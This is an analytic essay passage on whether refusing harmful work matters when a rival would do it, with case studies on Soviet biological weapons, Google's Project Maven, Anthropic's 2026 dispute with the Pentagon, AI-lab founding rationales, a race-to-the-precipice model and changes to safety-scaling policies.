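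Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and one of them, Leitenberg, seems to have shifted his emphasis. The 2012 history suggested that it might have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax programme massively, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says more cautiously that the campaign may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These statements are compatible if the false messages enlarged one part of a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

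The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained do not settle the matter. They never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and contain little evidence of what anyone believed in 1971. In any case, the false messages can excuse Soviet intelligence only for a time. The messages had stopped four years before the KGB officer briefed Alibek, and in the following two decades Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site.

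### Who needed an American programme

Several people had reasons to want the claim to be true. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wanted money for modern genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed for decades. He persuaded Leonid Brezhnev and the generals that the Americans would probably turn the new techniques into weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain influence and funds.

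Some colleagues of General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, thought biological weapons pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones. Nixon's decision seemed to prove them right, unless he had lied about it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that Nixon had lied, although no available document shows him doing so. Military intelligence would have been willing to help, since it often exaggerated American strength in ways that won money for the generals' favourite projects.

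It is less certain what the Soviet leaders believed. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of the intelligence services saw the raw reports and must have known that the American programme had ended. Alibek came to the same conclusion, because such capable agencies had found no real evidence that it continued. Both are inferences, and the leaders may have believed otherwise, since they were about to sign a treaty while breaking it and people who cheat tend to suspect others of cheating. They also had other enemies in mind. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Leitenberg found that the programme's weapons could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets.

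### The inspection of 1991

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was the first to alert Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied it existed, though Politburo documents show he knew about it. The two sides eventually agreed to visit each other's laboratories.

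Alibek had become Biopreparat's second-in-command in 1988, and his duties included hiding its work. When American and British inspectors came in January 1991, he hosted them and did his best to mislead them. That December he joined a delegation of thirteen to the United States, expecting to meet people as good at concealment as he was.

Before they left, a military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious American buildings. Alibek was stunned and wondered why he had never heard of this evidence. He had worked in the programme for sixteen years, apparently without seeing any proof of the threat that was supposed to justify it. Another delegate told Alibek that General Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had said to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons".

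At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the delegates insisted on seeing a round building identified in the briefing as a test chamber. It contained a heap of grey powder, which their hosts said was salt for icy roads. Colonel Vasiliev, who led the military group, tasted some and confirmed this. At Dugway in Utah, Alibek was alarmed to see a layout like that of a Soviet weapons site, but then noticed rusty hinges and flaking paint. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, he picked up a notebook from the dust whose entries dated from 1973. An officer on the bus there shouted for the driver to stop, ran to a water tower and climbed to the top.

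By then Alibek was convinced that the Americans had stopped. Lev Sandakchiev, from a Siberian virus institute, had already said so in Utah. General Urakov, who ran another institute, said nothing. The military members disagreed, and Vasiliev dismissed the whole tour as "eyewash".

These men had seen the same buildings, but they disagreed about how well the Americans could hide things. Suppose, to invent some figures, that two delegates arrive 80% sure of a secret programme, and that both would expect the sites to look innocent if there were none. One thinks that a real programme would leave visible traces nine times out of ten, so the sites would look innocent only 10% of the time. After an innocent-looking visit, his confidence should fall to

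(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%

The other thinks the Americans could make the sites look innocent 95% of the time. The same calculation leaves him 79% sure, almost where he started. If he thinks his rival can hide everything, he can inspect for years and never change his mind, even though he isn't reasoning badly.

### What Alibek did next

The delegates returned to Moscow on 25 December 1991, the day Gorbachev resigned. According to the memoir, Kalinin and a colleague attached a "summary" to the delegation's report, claiming that it proved the Americans still had a weapons programme. The army's biological directorate recommended that offensive research continue. Alibek calls this the last straw. He resigned from Biopreparat, and Kalinin called him a traitor. Later, in 1992, Kazakhstan's defence ministry offered to make him a general in charge of a new directorate, which he took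 to be for biological weapons. He refused, fled to the United States with his family and told American officials what he knew.

So Alibek's conduct did change when the premise failed, but he had other reasons for the change. He had left the army on 13 January, using a resignation letter that dated from the failed coup of August 1991. He had lobbied to close the programme before he saw any American site, he despised Kalinin, and as a Kazakh he had become a foreigner in Moscow when the Soviet Union broke up. His account of his beliefs is also inconsistent. He writes that "we" never believed a word of Nixon's announcement, but also that by late 1991 he was "no longer as dismissive" of the American effort, which suggests he had earlier doubted there was much of one.

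He is also the only witness to the false summary, the offer from Kazakhstan and his quarrels with Kalinin, and all three make him look good. Historians contradict him on one important matter. He describes a 1988 meeting about arming intercontinental missiles with biological agents, but Leitenberg says that no evidence of such warheads has turned up. Members of the team that inspected Soviet sites in 1991 told the reviewer in The New York Review of Books that the book has many inaccuracies but doesn't exaggerate the size of the programme.

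### How far the false belief excuses

Alibek had a fair partial excuse in 1975. The state had lied to him since childhood, he couldn't check what the KGB officer said, and he tried to leave. But the same officer told him that a treaty banned the work, and his belief about America doesn't seem to be why he stayed. He writes that he knew his studies could be used to kill people and couldn't reconcile this with the pleasure he took in research. Feynman might have recognised this feeling from his own absorption in calculations at Los Alamos.

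By 1988 the excuse was much weaker. Alibek attended meetings at the Kremlin and helped run an organisation with some thirty thousand employees. Someone that senior ought to ask for the evidence, even at some risk, and his surprise at the satellite photographs suggests that he never did. The reviewer judged him more harshly, as a technocrat who never asked what the weapons were for, and contrasted him with the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who gave up designing hydrogen bombs to work for human rights. The reviewer also describes the biologist Matthew Meselson's proposal to make it a crime under international law to knowingly help develop biological weapons, and notes the objection that totalitarian governments may have left such people no choice.

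Kalinin and the intelligence chiefs cannot claim as much. When they said American conduct left them no choice, they were displacing responsibility onto a threat they themselves described to everyone below them. Some of them may have believed in the threat. But Biopreparat's budget depended on that belief, and if Alibek is right about the summary, Kalinin protected it when his own delegation returned without evidence of the threat.

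The Soviet leaders could have sought inspections to check whether the United States was hiding a programme. A government that really fears a rival's hidden programme has a strong reason to want inspections, even if it must open its own laboratories in return. But the Soviet government had a reason to avoid them, because inspectors would have found its own programme. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but its negotiators then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

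## Military AI contracts: what happened when a company refused

When a company turns down military work, outsiders can often see whether another company takes it, so they don't have to guess the replacement probability. Hardly any Soviet biologist, by contrast, could check whether the American rival existed. The US Department of Defense has twice lost an artificial intelligence supplier over such a refusal. Google decided in 2018 to stop helping the department analyse drone footage, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on their use. Other companies took over the work both times.

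### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and helped train it to pick out objects such as vehicles. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. This did not reassure many employees, because the people reviewing the images might be choosing whom to attack.

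In April 2018 The New York Times reported that over 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a military AI contract, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They also argued that the work was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon did it too. This argument addressed Google's reputation but not whether anyone would be safer if Google withdrew. By mid-May about 4,000 people had signed, nearly 5% of the staff, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning.

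On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The work continued without an obvious break. Early in 2019 Kent Walker, another Google executive, told staff that a different technology company would take over and use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of the work. By March 2019 the defence start-up Anduril had a Maven contract, and by the end of the year the data-analysis company Palantir had taken on a large part of the project.

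Maven has since grown from labelling video into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining many kinds of intelligence and helping officers choose targets. Nobody knows whether Google's managers, had the company stayed, would have resisted when the department asked for more. Someone who thinks Google should have stayed could argue that it would have kept the project narrow, but Google had defended the work as harmless, not as a way of keeping out a more reckless company.

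### Google's weapons pledge

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They included a promise, quoted by Alex Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), not to build or supply AI for weapons mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. That year DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014, pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's Jeff Dean, later the company's chief scientist, also signed the pledge.

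The principles had some effect on Google. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may not have been able to win anyway.

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He argued that companies needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, which is a worse-rival argument about authoritarian states. He later claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles", but Turner points out that this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from them.

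The first refusal therefore limited one company for less than seven years. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that it also made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google, because the company had dropped Maven and might back out again. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes the report as evidence that protest can make a government hesitate.

### What Anthropic refused

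The Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting" and military intelligence. Biddle (2026) reports these terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that a lawsuit forced the government to release.

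Anthropic was a willing military supplier. It was the first of these companies to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). But it refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted it to permit "all lawful use."

The difference matters because some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent may be legal. Turner argues that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so an agency could lawfully use a model to analyse huge amounts of data about Americans. The government argues that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. An officer who depends on a model in a crisis also needs to know that it will not refuse.

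Anthropic held to its restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

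Anthropic sued under two different laws and has so far won one case and lost the other. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August because the law behind it concerned sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but that the law depended on what Anthropic did, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

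### How long the replacement took

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth turned against Anthropic. Judging by the announcement, replacing Anthropic took a few hours.

Replacing Claude took about seven months in practice. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told journalists that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Maven work had moved "months ago". Maven, which Google's staff had refused to work on in 2018, had come to depend on Claude and now ran on the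 models of Anthropic's competitors.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own department's decision, so this is weak evidence that the substitutes are better. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. If the department still wants Mythos, it has not replaced everything Anthropic could supply.

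Anthropic's departure probably made the next refusal less effective. Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and the department now buys from several companies. If one of them withdraws, the others can take on its work much faster than they took on Anthropic's. The market now resembles the unrestricted one in the Amsterdam experiments, where a seller who stayed out prevented no trades.

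### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI's managers said they had kept the limits Anthropic wanted. In a published Q&A, OpenAI addressed whether it had signed the deal Anthropic refused. It said its contract has better guarantees than Anthropic's original one because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI's safety systems stay in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearance remain involved. It also said it had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

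If that is right, the department replaced Anthropic with a supplier whose limits were stronger. Critics immediately doubted the claim. Within days OpenAI published new wording on domestic surveillance, which nobody had yet signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that limiting only "intentional" surveillance was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he was "not confident in the language at all", though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

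Contract papers later showed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes. The request doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed, but it is relevant to the claim about safety systems, because those systems have less to do when a model rarely refuses.

Google signed in late April. Its contract includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026). Turner says the company also agreed to change its safety filters when the government asks. By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Fortune (2026) reported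 that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse them.

### Turner's campaign and departure

Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In January, after federal agents shot two people dead, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies. When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February, he turned to stopping a similar deal at Google.

Turner started by estimating who Google could replace. He thought the company would not care if a hundred research engineers like him resigned, but that losing Dean could leave its Gemini models in trouble. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner had lunch with him in March. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms, under which a review body would advise on military deals and the company would have to tell its AI staff if it overruled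 the advice. He sent the terms to Hassabis, who passed them to two senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at the proposal, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer.

Managers had told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about these issues and wouldn't sign. In April about 600 employees, roughly 0.3% of the staff, asked Pichai to reject classified work. A far larger share had protested about Maven. Google signed anyway, and Turner left on 9 June without another job. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over the deal in October. Dean had left by August, but Turner says no public information connects Dean's departure with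 the Pentagon.

Turner mainly criticizes the argument for staying in a position to influence decisions. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted to be present when a safety issue came up so he could help decide it. This is a worse-rival argument about a single job, since it assumes that whoever held the job instead would care less. Turner responds, "What steering?" The deal tested Google's limits more directly than anything before it, and he found no binding concession in it to employees with ethical objections.

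He admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse. He also guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least one binding term. That inference is weaker, because Dean could have made the threat and still won no binding terms, for instance if Pichai feared the government's retaliation more than Dean's departure. Three facts are documented: Dean signed the brief, the contract has no binding limits, and both men were still at Google when the contract was signed.

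One reader of Turner's essay suggested that a large company might do better to sign a contract and then quietly delay the work, as George could have done in the weapons laboratory. Turner replied that Google had given up its veto and agreed to adapt its safety filters, and that he saw no executive likely to try this.

### The case that refusal achieved nothing

After each refusal, the military still got what it wanted. No one has shown that Google's withdrawal from Maven caused any delay, while Anthropic's caused about seven months of disruption. The Pentagon now has more suppliers, most of them on looser terms than Anthropic's. Turner concedes that if Google had insisted on his contract terms, the Pentagon would have refused them and xAI would still have supplied its models.

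Anthropic also estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business because it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The seventeen former officials warn that developers will avoid setting safeguards if the department can impose the same designation over any safeguard it dislikes.

### The case that it set limits others had to answer

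Anthropic's two restrictions became the standard by which people judged other companies' contracts. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it would respect them, and changed its wording when critics were unconvinced. Google addressed both subjects in its contract, though only as a statement of intent. In May a Google spokesperson said the private and public sectors agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Antena 3, *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, 2026).

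The dispute probably influenced OpenAI's revision, given the timing. Google's wording is harder to attribute to the dispute, because its own staff had been demanding such limits since 2018. It is also easy to say what a system is not intended for. Journalists and legislators can hold companies to a norm they endorse in public, but a norm the companies cannot enforce doesn't stop an officer from using the model in ways it rules out.

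Little evidence suggests that the refusal affected prices. The four contracts of 2025 had the same ceiling before the dispute began, so they cannot show whether the department later paid more for a supplier without restrictions. Anthropic survived the dispute and raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, which Adevărul describes as the most ever raised in a listing. Its managers could not have counted on that in February, when they risked losing customers who also worked for the Pentagon.

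### What the two refusals say about the argument

The no-difference argument was right that someone else would do the work. Its claim that everything else would stay the same was less accurate, because the work moved late and under different contracts. We don't know whether that changed what happened to anyone under surveillance or in a war, because the networks are classified. Turner notes that even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

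Suppose Anthropic's managers had used the worse-rival argument in February, reasoning that they should accept the Pentagon's terms because it would otherwise turn to companies with weaker limits. They would have been right about the other companies. But Anthropic's limits were most of what made it the better supplier, and accepting meant giving them up. Claude might still have been more reliable than its competitors, or Anthropic's engineers more candid about its faults. Without an advantage of that kind, Anthropic would have been no better than the company it kept out. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's version of the argument if its safeguards work as OpenAI says.

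Turner's best hope was that several companies would refuse together. Suppose, for illustration, that three other companies could each replace the one that refuses, and that each independently has a 50% chance of refusing too. The chance that all three refuse is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one accepts is 87.5%. If one of them is certain to accept, as Turner thinks xAI was, that chance is 100%, whatever the others do.

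Yet a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have made a difference. The Pentagon would have been left with only Grok from the four companies it had chosen in 2025, and Michael called such dependence on one supplier a mistake. The government might then have had more reason to bargain, or it might have designated three companies instead of one. This was never tested, because OpenAI signed on the first day.

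## OpenAI, Anthropic and the claim to be the safer builder

Before Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about military contracts, the founders of both had used the worse-rival argument to explain why their companies should exist, as had Elon Musk when he started xAI. Their version differs from George's because George would keep the zealous chemist out of the weapons laboratory post by taking it himself, whereas someone who founds an AI company adds a laboratory and leaves every rival's open.

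### Three companies and the rivals they feared

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He did not explain in the email what Google would do worse. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and OpenAI launched that December. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

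In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building human-level AI before it did. The promise follows from the "if not us, someone worse" argument, which can justify racing only against less careful rivals.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020 to found Anthropic, which has competed with OpenAI since. Anthropic has called its strategy "a calculated bet", as quoted in Lawfare: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as reducing the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

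Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When he launched the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. He presented xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would be safe because it would find humanity interesting.

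If three firms each claim to be the safest, at most one is right. Each founder could make the more modest claim that their company is safer than the rival it was founded to oppose. OpenAI might have been safer than Google, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. But Musk and Amodei had both helped to run OpenAI, the company that Altman's argument produced, before founding competitors to it. Unless they were wrong about OpenAI, and so mistaken in their stated reason for adding competitors to the race, a founder's promise to be careful is a poor guide to what the company becomes.

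### The case for building it anyway

The defence starts from the claim that nobody can prevent powerful AI. Altman and two co-founders made this claim in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), arguing that such systems cost less to build every year, that the number of builders is growing, and that stopping development would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail (reported in Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*).

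They also thought the benefits were too large to give up. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Only the claim that stopping is impossible concerns rivals. Someone who believes stopping is undesirable would build AI even if nobody else were trying, so refuting the argument about rivals wouldn't change their mind.

In its 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic also argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It said that if the most careful researchers avoided such models, they would be studying obsolete ones. Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because research meant to make AI safe could also hasten dangerous AI. It said that if safety turned out to be very hard to achieve, its job would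 be to raise the alarm.

This claim has become stronger as models have improved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. But researchers don't have to build a model to study it. Amodei himself proposes that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. With that access, much of the research could continue without another company training another model. Until then, outside researchers depend on whatever access the companies give them, which is a fair point in Anthropic's favour.

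The last part of the defence is that a careful leader can change how its rivals behave, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This part matters most because it explains how a company could reduce risk without keeping any rival out. It is also the easiest to check, since what one company copies from another is often public.

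### What other companies copied

The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous model abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies, including xAI and Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because an independent evaluation group, now called METR, had helped to develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its own summit in November 2023. But Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and the rest followed within a couple of years.

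The second example took even less time. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says that neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

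OpenAI, like Anthropic, can set a precedent. Altman said in September that the older frameworks had focused on the release of finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large training run likely to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he hoped other laboratories would build on this.

Companies have copied documents and promises, and may have copied some of the practice behind them, but this doesn't show how much risk the copying removed. Anthropic's critics also point out that Anthropic didn't have to lead the race to be copied. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, saying that the Race to the Top still works from behind, only less powerfully. If so, the benefit of leading is the extra influence it brings, which has to outweigh whatever danger the leader adds by going faster.

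### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined that danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses how careful to be, a number s from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

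capability − s

When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety. A team values its own safe AI at 1, another team's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. With n teams, each does best by choosing

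s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5. Two teams both choose full safety. When a third team enters, all three lower s to two-thirds, which means a 33% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 60%. Nobody in the model is reckless by temperament. Each team gives up some safety because it would rather take a risk than lose, and each expects the others to reason the same way.

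The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows its own capability c, but not the others', chooses a level of care equal to c / (1 + (n − 1) × e). If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a level of care equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If it took any more care, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. These are the calculated average chances of disaster for μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

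| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Armstrong and his colleagues summarised their result as danger increasing the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In this table, public knowledge is a little safer than private knowledge, but their summary holds when skill matters more. With two teams and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, about 5% if each knows only its own capability and 12% if everything is public.

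Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk either. If teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing (e = 0.1, μ = 1), a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39% to 38%, because the likely winner is then more capable and can take more care.

The founders of Anthropic could object that the model leaves out everything they hoped to contribute. All its teams have the same values, so none can care more about safety than its rivals do. No team copies a safety technique, signs an agreement or obeys a law, and the first to finish takes everything. These are serious omissions, but the model still shows what the defence has to overcome. A new company puts pressure on the others even if its intentions are good, so its influence has to make them careful enough to offset that pressure.

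### How a rumour hurried ChatGPT

In June 2026 Reuters published evidence of that pressure. Its report, which The Star republished as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), begins by claiming that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and kept it from the public while doing safety research. OpenAI was working on its own assistant and at one point considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, which carries the Reuters account, attributes this to four people familiar with the matter.

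Anthropic did show restraint, and it probably lost the lead as a result. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then spent about three years catching up. Yet the company affected the race even before it released anything, because a rival had heard that a release might be coming.

The rumour seems to have brought ChatGPT forward by only about three and a half months, if OpenAI would otherwise have kept to March, and GPT-4 was coming regardless. ChatGPT's success had a larger effect because it disrupted other technology companies' plans, though another chatbot might have had the same success in 2023. The account's sources are anonymous, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. But the account fits the companies' later behaviour. Each has copied the other's capabilities at least as readily as its safety practices. Amodei moved researchers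 to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early results, and when Anthropic's coding tool became popular a year later, OpenAI put more resources into its own.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and says that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly for six years, but he believes its record vindicates the strategy. thezvi answers that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, which is a bad trade if the standard Anthropic regards as the top is still far from safe.

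So the condition that taking part should add no danger does not hold here, and the argument depends on whether the benefit outweighs the added danger. Anthropic's entry brought some releases forward by months, but it also helped to make safety frameworks standard. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh one effect against the other.

### How the argument entered Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy made its bet easier to trust. The company promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. It allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

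Anthropic widened the exception in the October 2024 version, writing that it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. This is the no-difference argument, although Anthropic added that it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI put a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, with its own conditions. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, companies can evidently converge on looser rules as well as stricter ones.

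Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still says it would delay development, but only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and it had a significant lead. It argues in the document that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards so demanding that it doubted any company could achieve them alone.

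The race model gives this reasoning some support, because in it the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. A company that makes a promise regardless of what its rivals do may also break it when it matters, and Anthropic could say it was more honest to withdraw the promise beforehand.

Critics were not persuaded. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic also had plenty of competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and knew that some of them might be careless. A commitment to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, which is normally when rivals are close. The new condition removes the commitment in exactly those circumstances. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have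 to keep this pledge, because one of its rivals would never slow down.

A month before version 3, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against both complacency and what he called doomerism. The critic thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay good in many respects but objected that Amodei still affirmed Anthropic's commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. On paper, the argument now had few limits left, but Anthropic slowed down nine months later anyway.

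### OpenAI publishes its losses

In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps that a company racing its rivals would normally avoid. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that the company had kept secret for years.

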